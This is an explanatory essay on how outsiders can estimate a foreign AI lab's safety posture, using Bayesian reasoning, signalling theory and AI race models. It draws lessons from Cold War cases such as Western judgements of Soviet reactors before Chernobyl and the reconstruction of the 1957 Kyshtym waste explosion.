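# What outside observers can learn about a foreign AI lab's safety posture

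## What a safety posture is and when a signal is informative

An organisation's safety posture is what it does to prevent, detect, contain and report accidents. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), this includes testing models before release, limiting what software agents may do, monitoring models for misbehaviour, and having the means to shut them off. It also includes whether the company tells regulators and the public when something goes wrong. Most of this happens out of sight, and outside observers such as governments, foreign testing institutes, researchers and journalists usually have neither authority over the company nor free access to it. They have to infer its safety posture from what the company publishes, what leaks, and what they can measure at a distance. A signal is anything they can observe that might change their estimate of that posture.

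Safety posture is easily confused with capability, security against theft, and public attitude. Capability is how powerful a lab's technology is. It doesn't determine how carefully the lab tests, though careless testing can lead to more harm when the technology is more powerful. Security against theft is also separate, since a lab that protects its models from foreign hackers may still let those models act unsupervised on its own network. Security can even work against safety, because the secrecy that keeps thieves out also keeps assessors out. Public attitude is what a lab says about risk, such as a chief executive's speeches about catastrophe, and an observer has to check separately whether the lab's conduct matches it.

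Whether a lab is foreign depends on the observer's country. An American official judging a Chinese lab, a Chinese official judging an American one, and a Brazilian official judging both must all infer safety posture from the outside, but they have different access and prejudices.

### Three questions that need different evidence

An outsider may want to know whether an accident has happened, how likely one is, or whether the organisation would report and contain it.

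Traces such as fallout, sick workers, or an unexplained entry in somebody else's server logs can settle whether an accident has happened. The Los Alamos study of the Soviet nuclear site near Kyshtym was an attempt to find this out from outside.

One year without an accident cannot establish how likely accidents are, because likelihood is a rate. A lab with a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident each year and a lab with a one-in-five chance will both usually get through the year without one. The useful evidence is about procedures, staffing, near misses and the record of similar organisations.

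Whether a lab would report and contain an accident depends on incentives and authority. Relevant evidence includes whether an engineer can halt a system without asking a manager, whether the law requires notification, and whether news of recent minor incidents came from the lab or from the victims. Willingness to disclose accidents is separate from how often they happen, since a lab with few accidents may hide them and a lab with many may disclose them promptly. An overall grade like the one the AI Safety Index gives each company combines these traits, so an observer who needs to know about only one may learn little from it.

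### Who asks, and what the answer changes

Governments want to know a foreign lab's safety posture because an accident abroad may affect their own country, and because they must decide whether to warn, help, negotiate or compete. Businesses want to know before they build on a foreign model, and rival developers want to know because their own restraint may depend on it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, leaned towards supporting a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes two research directions that would help outside observers. One is shared incident reporting, and the other is hardware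 mechanisms that would let companies or states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary information.

Formal models of technology races suggest that believing a rival is careless can make a competitor less careful. In an early model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams cut precautions in response to each other's cuts until none gains by cutting further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) adds luck and gives a state a share of the prize if a rival wins safely, but nothing if anyone causes a disaster. Unless that share is zero, a state that thinks its rival is unsafe expects less from losing, so it has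 more reason to cut its own precautions to win. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each stop advancing a dangerous technology if the other did, but each fears that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. With low trust, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

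Better information does not always help in these models. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger rises as teams learn about capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues used a more general contest and found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when small leads decide the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick detection of a rival's stop can tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first, while very slow detection makes racing forever self-sustaining. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. These four papers concern what rivals know about each other's progress or stopping. None models a rival's testing or reporting in any detail, so they bear on safety posture only by analogy.

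*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little experimental evidence too. Paired participants chose each round between a Safe move worth one step of progress and an Unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were a little under twice as high after the opponent had just played Unsafe, other things equal. This finding is exploratory, and neither of the study's two preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and personal taste for risk, was supported. Participants also saw what their opponent had done, whereas a lab or a ministry reacts to an estimate of what a foreign rival is doing. If the estimate is wrong, it may become less cautious in response to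 something the rival never did.

### How far a signal should move an estimate

Suppose, to keep things simple, that every lab is either careful or careless. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of a signal on an observer's estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the lab is careless divided by the probability that it is careful. The prior odds are the odds before the signal is observed, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the lab is careless divided by its probability if the lab is careful. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information, a ratio above 1 points towards carelessness, and one below 1 points towards care.

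The prior should normally start from a base rate, which is how often the thing in question occurs among comparable organisations. If 30 in every 100 labs are careless, the prior odds that a given lab is careless are 30 to 70, or 0.43. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.)

Now the lab publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Nearly all careful labs, say 95%, publish one. But most careless labs, say 80%, do too, because customers and regulators like to see such policies and writing one takes little effort. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. The posterior odds are 0.36, so the observer's probability that the lab is careless falls only from 30% to about 27%.

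A rarer signal is the appearance of internal documents showing that managers released a model after it had failed the company's own test. If this happens in a given year at 12% of careless labs and, through forgery or misunderstanding, at 1% of careful ones, the likelihood ratio is 12. Seeing the signal then raises the odds that the lab is careless from 0.43 to 5.1, and the probability from 30% to 84%. The signal is strong because careful labs hardly ever produce it, even though most careless labs don't produce it in a given year either.

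The same documents would support a different conclusion if careless labs were rarer. If only 5 labs in 100 were careless, the prior odds of carelessness would be 1 to 19, and a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the probability to 39%, so the lab would still more likely be careful than not. The base rate for advanced AI developers is hard to estimate because there are few of them and it is unclear whether a Chinese start-up belongs in the same class as a division of an American conglomerate.

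Now suppose that two newspapers report the failed test. The second report multiplies the odds by the probability that a careless lab would produce it, given the first report, divided by the same probability for a careful lab. Using 12 again, which gives odds of about 62 and a probability of 98%, is legitimate only if the reports are independent once we fix whether the lab is careful or careless. If both newspapers relied on one former employee, the second would have run the story about as readily whether or not the employee was right, so the factor is close to 1 and the estimate stays at 84%. Suppose instead that the second newspaper did some checking of its own, and would have followed up nine times in ten if the lab was careless and the story true, but six times in ten if the lab was careful. The factor is then 1.5, and the estimate rises to 89%. An observer who cannot trace the reports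 to their origin does not know which of these figures to use. This is common with foreign labs, where a great deal of commentary may come from a few leaks and a few translators.

### Cheap and costly signals

Whether a signal has a ratio far from 1 depends largely on how easily a careless lab can send it without doing what it stands for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this "fakeability".

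One of the idea's two main sources is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which dealt with how states try to read each other's intentions. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) explains that Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

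The other is the economist Michael Spence, whose *Job Market Signaling* (1973) borrowed Jervis's terms but defined them slightly differently. He defined an index as an observable attribute that a person cannot alter, such as age, and a signal as one that a person can alter by spending money, time or effort, such as education. He then asked when an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is could learn anything about it from the applicant's education.

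In the worked example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and schooling does not change this. Reaching a level y of schooling costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, in money and effort together. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y\* raises a worker's pay by 1. That is not worth it for less productive workers if y\* is above 1, but it is worth it for more productive workers if y\*/2 is below 1, so if y\* is below 2. When y\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, and the employer's belief that schooling goes with productivity is correct. When y\* is below 1, everyone reaches it, so the employer learns nothing about who is more productive.

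A signal is informative only if it is harder for a careless lab to send than for a careful one. Spence was explicit that without this difference, everyone invests alike and the observer cannot tell them apart. This is easy to forget with AI companies because the sums are so large. A testing centre may cost a fortune, but a careless lab with rich backers can build one as easily as a careful lab can. An outside audit with full access to internal records might cost much less and still separate the two, because the careless lab would also face embarrassment, delay and lost customers.

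CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on failing to make good, and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Policy statements; promises to test and evaluate models |
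| Sunk costs | At the outset | Licensing and registration requirements; large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification; accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with a chance to recoup | More interpretable models; work on standards |

A foreign lab's promise to test ties its hands only if somebody would notice a breach, and an outsider without access often would not. Installment costs look more informative, since a lab that becomes careless must either keep bearing them or visibly stop.

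Even a good signal can go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard signalling theory treats the sender's type as fixed, although the people in charge and their aims change. They call this the type shift problem. It also applies to AI labs, since an audit that showed a lab to be careful is weaker evidence after its management changes.

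A further and probably more serious difference from Spence's job market is that outside observers seldom find out which foreign labs were careless, so they can go on trusting a worthless signal for years. Spence's employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about schooling.

### When silence counts

Silence about an event is evidence that it didn't happen to the extent that an observer would have expected to hear about it if it had. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab had a serious accident last year. If outsiders would learn of nine in ten such accidents, hearing nothing lowers that probability to about 1%. If they would learn of only one in ten, it falls to about 9%. An observer therefore needs some idea of how likely the lab or anyone else would be to report an accident before treating silence as reassuring.

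The same reasoning applies to signals of carelessness in general, and the absence of a signal can be worth much more or much less than its presence. Here are the two invented cases again, starting from 30%:

| Signal | Share of careless labs | Share of careful labs | Chance lab is careless if signal appears | Chance lab is careless if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 80% | 95% | 27% | 63% |
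| Leaked proof of an ignored test | 12% | 1% | 84% | 28% |

Publishing a framework is only weak evidence that a lab is careful, but not having one is a bad sign, because we assume that few careful labs lack one. Observers learn more from the presence of the leak than from its absence.

Evidence from a clean record builds up slowly. If careless labs have a serious accident one year in five and careful labs one year in twenty, a single clean year has a likelihood ratio of 0.84, which makes it no more informative than the published framework. Ten clean years bring the ratio down to 0.18 and lower the estimated probability that the lab is careless from 30% to 7%. This assumes that the years are independent, that the lab has not changed, and that outsiders would have heard of every accident. No lab has ten years of experience with systems like today's most advanced ones.

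Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet that have little to do with safety. One result in the arms-race literature that Emery-Xu and colleagues review is that states prefer to hide their capabilities to bargain better, even when this raises the risk of war. Labs have trade secrets, lawyers and security services to think about. Withholding safety information becomes suspicious when a careful lab could disclose it with little effort or harm to itself, outsiders could check it, and comparable labs do disclose it. If any of these conditions fails, careful and careless labs may both say nothing, and the ratio moves back towards 1.

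How much an organisation reveals can also make it look safer or less safe than it is, an effect called disclosure bias. Suppose one lab has ten incidents in a year and reports eight, while another has forty and reports four. Anyone counting reports will think the second lab is twice as safe, although it has four times as many incidents.

### Errors the observer brings

Choosing the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarises decades of psychological research in which people broke the rules of probability, overlooked missing information and were too confident in their own judgements. A familiar example is neglecting base rates, as when a vivid leak about one lab distracts observers from asking how many similar labs are careless.

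Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a foreign organisation works as one's own would. The analyst takes likelihoods that hold at home and applies them abroad. In the example of the missing safety framework, the ratio was 4 because 20% of careless labs lacked a public framework, against 5% of careful ones. But if companies in the lab's own country send their test results to a ministry and rarely publish anything, perhaps 90% of careless labs and 85% of careful ones have no public framework. The ratio is then about 1.06, and an analyst who uses 4 will condemn a lab for following local custom. The error can also make a lab look safer than the evidence warrants. An analyst used to a free press and to employees who talk to reporters may be reassured by a year without reported problems abroad, when nobody there was able to speak.

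Hostility also distorts judgment. In Snyder's account of Jervis's later work, decision-makers see what they expect to see. They overestimate how much of the harm an opponent causes is intended, and underestimate how much the opponent is reacting to them. More information does not necessarily correct this. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) is based on articles he wrote for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 1978 and 1986. In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin warns that analysts too often fit new information into the model they already hold instead of using it to test that model. An analyst convinced that a foreign lab is reckless can take a new safety policy as a cover for recklessness and the lack of one as proof of it. They can't both be evidence of recklessness, because if seeing a policy raises the probability that the lab is reckless,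 seeing none must lower it.

Intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to a judgement to try to show how good the evidence is, separately from how probable the conclusion is. An analyst can therefore judge a lab "probably careless" with low confidence, which does not mean "probably not careless". Confidence can be low because an estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. The 84% estimate from the leaked documents assumed that careful labs produce such a leak only 1% of the time, but nobody really knows that figure for a foreign lab. If it were 4%, because forgeries are common or translations poor, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate 56%. An analyst who cannot tell whether the figure is 1% or 4% should still report "probably careless", but should add that the evidence is thin and that one more good source could change the answer.

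## Nuclear accident risk judged before the accident

On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded. Foreign officials and researchers had been writing about Soviet nuclear power for years, so we can look up how they judged its safety before the accident. Opinions from after the accident are much weaker evidence of foresight, because by then everyone knew which reactor had exploded.

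### An American assessment from 1981

*The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry* (1981) is a chapter in a study of Soviet energy by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. The study covered how much energy the Soviet Union could produce and what Western equipment might add, so the chapter's main conclusion is about output. OTA expected the Soviet Union to have at best 75,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1990, short of a probable target of 80,000.

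OTA devoted about a page to safety. It found "relatively little anxiety over safety and environmental issues compared to the West" and attributed this to an official faith in technology. The Soviet press blamed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania on profit-seeking private firms. In 1971 A. M. Petrosyants, chairman of the state committee for atomic energy, had written that nuclear stations were no more dangerous than any other industrial plant and could stand inside large cities. Soviet planners were acting on this view and intended to build nuclear plants in urban areas. They wanted the plants to heat homes as well as generate electricity, and hot water loses heat as it travels through pipes.

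The remark about anxiety looks far-sighted now, but it describes officials' attitude toward the whole industry, so nobody could have used it to identify which reactors were dangerous. The plan to build in cities is somewhat better evidence because it would have been costly to carry out. It suggests that officials believed their own safety claims, though not that the claims were true.

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK (from the Russian for "large capacity channel reactor"), a large stack of graphite with tubes running through it for fuel and cooling water. OTA listed several advantages of the design. Workers could assemble nearly all of it on site, and operators could refuel it, or find and replace a failed fuel element, without shutting it down. It also ran on lightly enriched uranium and produced more plutonium than the other common Soviet type. OTA took part of this from US regulators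 who had visited the Soviet Union in 1978. It gave no similar list of disadvantages. It noted that only the Soviet Union was still building such reactors and that the United States had dropped its plans for a commercial version, but gave no reason.

The chapter does not mention containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor breaks open. It also does not discuss how an RBMK behaves when its cooling water boils away. Its only mention of Soviet accidents is a passing reference to recent Western publicity about "alleged" ones. Yet OTA had collected facts that a safety analyst would have wanted. Western observers had seen manually operated plumbing in reactor cooling systems and had called the control computers primitive. Soviet newspapers complained of late or defective equipment and a shortage of skilled workers, even at a showpiece reactor. OTA considered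 all of this for its effect on the construction schedule. It even treated the standard RBMK as the proven design to fall back on if a larger version had problems.

OTA did not set out to forecast safety, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But a reader in 1981 could easily have inferred from a long, well-informed chapter with no serious safety warning that there was little to warn about.

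### What was wrong with the reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the flaws in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revision of its first report on the disaster. The most important was the effect of steam on the chain reaction. The reaction in this kind of reactor needs something to slow the neutrons down. In an RBMK, the graphite mostly does this, while the cooling water mainly absorbs neutrons. When water turns to steam, the core loses an absorber but keeps the graphite, so the reaction can speed up, producing more heat and more steam.

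Physicists describe this with the void coefficient, the change in reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) for a given change in the share of steam in the coolant. If it is positive, more steam raises the power. Soviet design documents gave a negative value for both a new core and normal operation, but studies after the accident found that it was negative only with fresh fuel. In a core that had settled into normal operation, losing all the coolant would have added reactivity equal to four to five times β, the fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Above one β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

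The shutdown system made this worse. Operators stop a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite below the absorber, with water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel, so an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing power in the lower part of the core before the absorber arrived. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

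At low power, operators could also have no working detectors inside the core. They then had to rely largely on experience and might need to make as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a result.

Some of these flaws were easier for outsiders to find than others. The lack of a strong containment was a basic feature of the plant's construction. Anyone who knew that the reactor combined graphite with boiling water, as OTA did, also had grounds to suspect a positive void coefficient. However, its size depended on the fuel and the number of absorbers in the core, and the design documents gave it the wrong sign. The effect of the rods depended on the dimensions of parts inside the channels, which would have been very hard to guess from abroad.

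Even direct access to Soviet experts did not reveal everything at once. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules. The foreign specialists found this plausible and, as the IAEA later acknowledged, did not try to develop alternative scenarios. They did learn about the steam problem. Experts who had read the Soviet report told the Los Angeles Times (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) that the Soviet authorities seemed to recognise that design flaws had contributed.

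### What the British and the CIA knew

British engineers had studied the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, ten years before the accident. Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the MP Frank Dobson asked for a copy of the safety assessment of such a reactor on 23 May 1986. Alastair Goodlad, an energy minister, promised to place *The Russian Graphite Moderated Channel Tube Reactor* in the Commons library. The Nuclear Power Company, a British reactor builder, had prepared the report in 1976. Goodlad did not describe its findings, so his answer doesn't show that the engineers had spotted the steam problem or the problem with the control rods.

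Eleven days earlier, Dobson had also asked whether the Soviet Union had ever received a safety assessment of such a reactor by the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran most power stations in England and Wales. Hansard records the reply as "No". He may have meant a different document, since he named a different organisation. If it was the same one, any warning in it did not reach the Soviet Union.

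In the autumn of 1986 the Board's chairman, Lord Marshall, wrote that an RBMK would probably not have obtained a British licence easily (Marshall 1986). He was writing after the accident, but outsiders could have applied the same test earlier, since comparing a foreign design with domestic licensing rules requires no secret information. According to Goodlad's answer, Britain would require any water-cooled reactor to have a second containment able to hold escaping coolant, and Chernobyl's had been too weak.

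Most of Britain's own reactors, however, had no second containment either. Their coolant was a gas that never became more than mildly radioactive, so British engineers had judged a second containment unnecessary. An analyst who only counted containments would have marked down British stations along with Soviet ones. To assess another country's reactors, an analyst has to apply the reason behind a rule rather than the rule itself, which requires knowing how those reactors work.

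It is unclear whether the CIA had judged the RBMK unsafe before the accident. Its *Chernobyl’* (1987), which covers the safety of the basic design, dates from August 1987. In another paper (1987), from June, the CIA predicted that manufacturing problems and construction delays would hold back the Soviet nuclear programme more than the disaster would. It expected the accident to reduce the 35 reactors planned for 1986 to 1990 by only three or four. Like OTA, the CIA's analysts were mainly interested in how much electricity the Soviet Union would have.

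### What Soviet insiders knew

On 21 February 1979 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret letter about Chernobyl. The KGB (1979) had found that builders of the second unit were departing from the design in ways that "could lead to mishaps and accidents". Some pillars in the generator hall were up to 100 millimetres out of line, and some wall panels up to 150. A deputy head of construction had ordered workers to fill in the foundations where the waterproofing was damaged, which risked letting groundwater in and contamination out. Interruptions in pouring the heaviest concrete had left gaps and layers in it. There had also been 170 injuries at work in nine months.

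The KGB letter reported crooked pillars in the second unit, which had nothing to do with the explosion in the fourth. It does not discuss the physics of the reactor, so it did not warn the Soviet leadership of this accident. We also remember the letter because the accident happened at Chernobyl. OTA had found similar public complaints about nuclear construction elsewhere in the Soviet Union. If the KGB could have written a similar letter about most such sites, the likelihood ratio for Chernobyl in particular was close to 1. A foreign spy who obtained the letter would have learned something about Soviet building standards but very little about which reactor would explode.

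Soviet engineers had a much more relevant warning from a 1975 accident at the first Leningrad RBMK. After it, they limited how far operators could reduce the margin of control left in the rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Yet the people running the reactors did not learn enough from such events, which the IAEA blamed on poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, and on a failure to pass on operating experience. Even someone inside the industry could therefore have been badly informed.

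On 3 July 1986, soon after the accident, Boris Shcherbina, who led the official investigation, told the Politburo that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous" by design and called for an end to building them. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, has published the record of that discussion, and mashupmaster reposted the Archive's account in *Hidden Cold War History*.

The Soviet nuclear industry had publicly claimed an almost perfect record. Marples (1986), in *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR*, quotes a Radio Moscow programme of April 1985 in which the presenter told a British listener that no Soviet nuclear station had ever had a major accident harmful to health. In February 1986 Radio Kiev claimed that there had not been a single incident in 25 years. Marples points to a steam generator breakdown at the Rovno station in 1981 that the authorities never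 officially admitted. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post and so a weak source, reports at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl, all of them secret. Whatever the exact number, outsiders could not have used the official record to estimate the risk.

### The Most Dangerous Reactors project

In 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Department of Energy (DOE) began a project to warn American policy-makers of imminent accidents at foreign nuclear power stations, something OTA had not set out to do. The project concentrated on Soviet-designed reactors and tried to identify those most likely to have an accident, as DOE's Office of Energy Intelligence explained in *Most Dangerous Reactors* (1995).

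A panel of experts from industry, universities, research, regulation and intelligence devised the method. It assessed each plant on seven criteria:

- plant design
- conduct of operations
- plant condition
- regulatory oversight
- external events
- support infrastructure
- socio-political environment

Each plant that looked unusually accident-prone got a Reactor Risk Profile, which gave an overall safety grade and summarized the main findings. A separate profile estimated the consequences of various accidents at the site, including radiation doses, likely wind directions and the area's dependence on the plant's electricity. Keeping the two apart was sensible because a badly run plant in an empty region calls for a different response than a well-run plant beside a city.

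By February 1995 the DOE office had surveyed nine plants. It provisionally listed the four worst as Chernobyl in Ukraine (where other reactors were still running), Kozloduy in Bulgaria, Kola in Russia and Ignalina in Lithuania. Metsamor in Armenia was under review.

Much of this list followed from reactor type alone. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 58 operating Soviet-designed reactors in *International Assistance Efforts to Make Soviet-Designed Reactors Safer* (1994). Western experts generally agreed that 25 of them fell well below international standards and would cost too much to upgrade. Fifteen were RBMKs, including those at Chernobyl and Ignalina. The other ten were VVER-440/230s, an early pressurised-water model used at Kozloduy and Kola. An observer who knew only the reactor type would already have suspected all four plants.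 The seven criteria could still help by separating better plants from worse ones within these two groups, for instance Chernobyl from the eleven RBMKs in Russia. But the DOE's summary does not name the five plants that came out better, so it is hard to judge how much the criteria helped.

None of the four plants has had a severe accident since. Chernobyl's last reactor closed in 2000, according to Wikipedia's *RBMK*. As a condition of joining the European Union, Lithuania shut Ignalina's two reactors in 2004 and 2009, and Bulgaria closed Kozloduy's four oldest by the end of 2006. Kola's operators upgraded its reactors and kept them running.

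The next severe accident happened in Japan in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi station and three reactors of American design melted down. In 1994 the GAO had named Japan among the countries whose safety procedures Soviet-trained operators needed to learn, and Japan was a major donor to the programme for making those operators' reactors safer. The DOE's criteria included external events and regulatory oversight, both of which mattered at Fukushima. They might have revealed the danger if anyone had applied them there, but analysts looked mainly at the reactors they already distrusted.

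### Why the outcomes settle so little

The ranking may still have been correct. If each reactor has the same chance p of a severe accident every year, independently of the others, the chance of no accident in N reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) is (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance for three accident rates and three lengths of accident-free record.

| Reactor-years without a severe accident | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 |
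|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 140 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 360 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Ten reactors accumulate 140 reactor-years in 14 years. The chance of no accidents in that time is 87% if the accident rate is 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, and 99% if the rate is ten times lower. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.88, so an observer who initially thought the two rates equally probable would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 47%. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 would take almost 2,600 reactor-years without an accident.

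The top row roughly matches OTA's situation. Based on the start dates in OTA's table, the seven large RBMKs then running had accumulated about 25 reactor-years by the end of 1980. Even at a disastrous rate of one severe accident per 100 reactor-years, they would have had a 78% chance of reaching that point without one. So OTA could have learned very little from the record, even if Soviet officials had been completely honest about it.

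The bottom row matches a claim in Wikipedia's article that about a dozen RBMKs have run for over thirty years since Chernobyl without serious incident, after engineers corrected most of the flaws. If that is true, it is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100. It is much weaker evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a rate that would still be high for a fleet of that size.

A single accident is far more informative than a clean record of the same length. The chance of at least one accident in 140 reactor-years is 13% at the higher of the two rates compared above and 1.4% at the lower, a ratio of about 9. An observer who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability would raise it to 90% after an accident.

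Fukushima was not one of the plants that the DOE had ranked, however, so the accident there is little evidence of whether the ranking was right. If, for example, the DOE had correctly picked out ten reactors with an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, and the world's other 400 had a rate of 1 in 10,000, the ten would produce an accident every 100 years on average and the 400 would produce one every 25 years. Four times out of five, the next accident would happen at a reactor that was not on the list, though the list would still be useful to a government worried about particular plants.

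Warnings can also prevent the accidents they predict. In 1991 the European Union allocated nearly $14 million to improve the four old reactors at Kozloduy in Bulgaria, and several experts who visited afterwards told the GAO that the plant was safer. Closing reactors removed the danger altogether. Kozloduy's clean record therefore can't show whether the warning was right. Foreigners may have prevented an accident by paying for repairs and pressing for the plant's closure, or it may never have been as dangerous as they thought.

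Smaller incidents offer a more practical test because there are many more of them. The GAO cited a DOE figure of over 100 fires at nuclear plants in the Soviet Union between 1980 and 1988. In 1991 a fire at Chernobyl's second unit destroyed a turbine hall and disabled safety systems. Suppose that badly run plants average two fires a year and well-run ones average one. If fires occur independently, a record of 20 fires in ten years is about 48 times as likely at a badly run plant as at a well-run one. An observer could check a ranking of plants against fire counts like these within a few years. This would work only if the plants reported their fires equally fully, and before 1986 Soviet plants did not reliably report them to outsiders.

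## Nuclear accidents that were hidden, reconstructed from outside

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a nuclear accident even if the plant doesn't report it. Radioactive material drifts across borders, settles on land and water, and stays measurable for years, and its make-up gives clues to its source. Scientists have used these traces to reconstruct accidents that the Soviet and Russian authorities hid or played down. A 1957 explosion in the Urals is the best case for judging their methods, because several teams examined much the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions.

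### The explosion near Kyshtym

The Mayak complex, east of the town of Kyshtym, made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. This process produced highly radioactive liquid waste, which the plant stored in steel tanks set in concrete-lined trenches. Radioactive decay heats this waste, so the tanks needed constant cooling.

Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, explained what went wrong. In 1956 the plant shut down a faulty heat exchanger on one tank. The design did not allow for repairs, and the plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling. Over the following year the water evaporated and left a layer of explosive nitrates and acetates. On 29 September 1957 a spark from a faulty instrument set it off.

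The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second). About 90% of this fell close to the tank. The other 2 million curies rose in a cloud a kilometre high and left a trail of contamination about 300 kilometres long. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

### What the CIA had heard

Stories about the accident reached the CIA within months. In November 1977 the agency released eleven heavily edited documents to the campaign group Critical Mass and withheld fifteen others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attached the released ones to a briefing paper, which anyone can now read in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. Most of the accounts give a date for the accident, but none gives the right one:

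| Date of report | Date given for the accident | What the source described |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion, with several score dead |
| March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An unspecified accident at a plant near Kasli; food shops closed in Kamensk-Uralskiy |
| February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion, nuclear or chemical, that wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant |
| December 1961 | May 1961, then April 1960 | A huge explosion, red dust on the trees, and patients whose skin was peeling off |
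| September 1976 | About 1956 | A flash that lit up the sky, and hospitals full of casualties |
| March 1977 | 1958 | A blast at a store of nuclear waste, and a stretch of empty land |

The sources agreed on the province, and several described radiation or villages that the authorities had emptied. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had learned of the accident independently, but many were repeating rumors that had circulated in the region for years. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that a serious accident had happened near Kyshtym, but not what kind it was. Only the March 1977 report attributed the accident to an explosion in stored waste. Another report from that year suggested that a 20-megaton bomb test had emptied the land.

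In December 1976, CIA imagery analysts also searched photographs for a nuclear waste burial ground near the town of Blagoveshchensk and found none. American officials had understood from the first public account that the accident happened near there, but Blagoveshchensk is west of the Urals and Mayak is east of them. The failed search therefore gave no evidence about whether the accident had happened.

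The US Department of Energy accepted that there had been some kind of nuclear accident but not that waste had exploded. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, told a congressman that the department, in its own safety studies, had been unable to conceive of a credible way for radioactive waste to explode. Myers had no concrete information about Soviet waste practices in the 1950s but assumed they were much like American ones, with "modern steel tankage" for the most dangerous liquids. Mayak did have steel tanks, but it had stopped cooling one of them.

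### Evidence in the ecology journals

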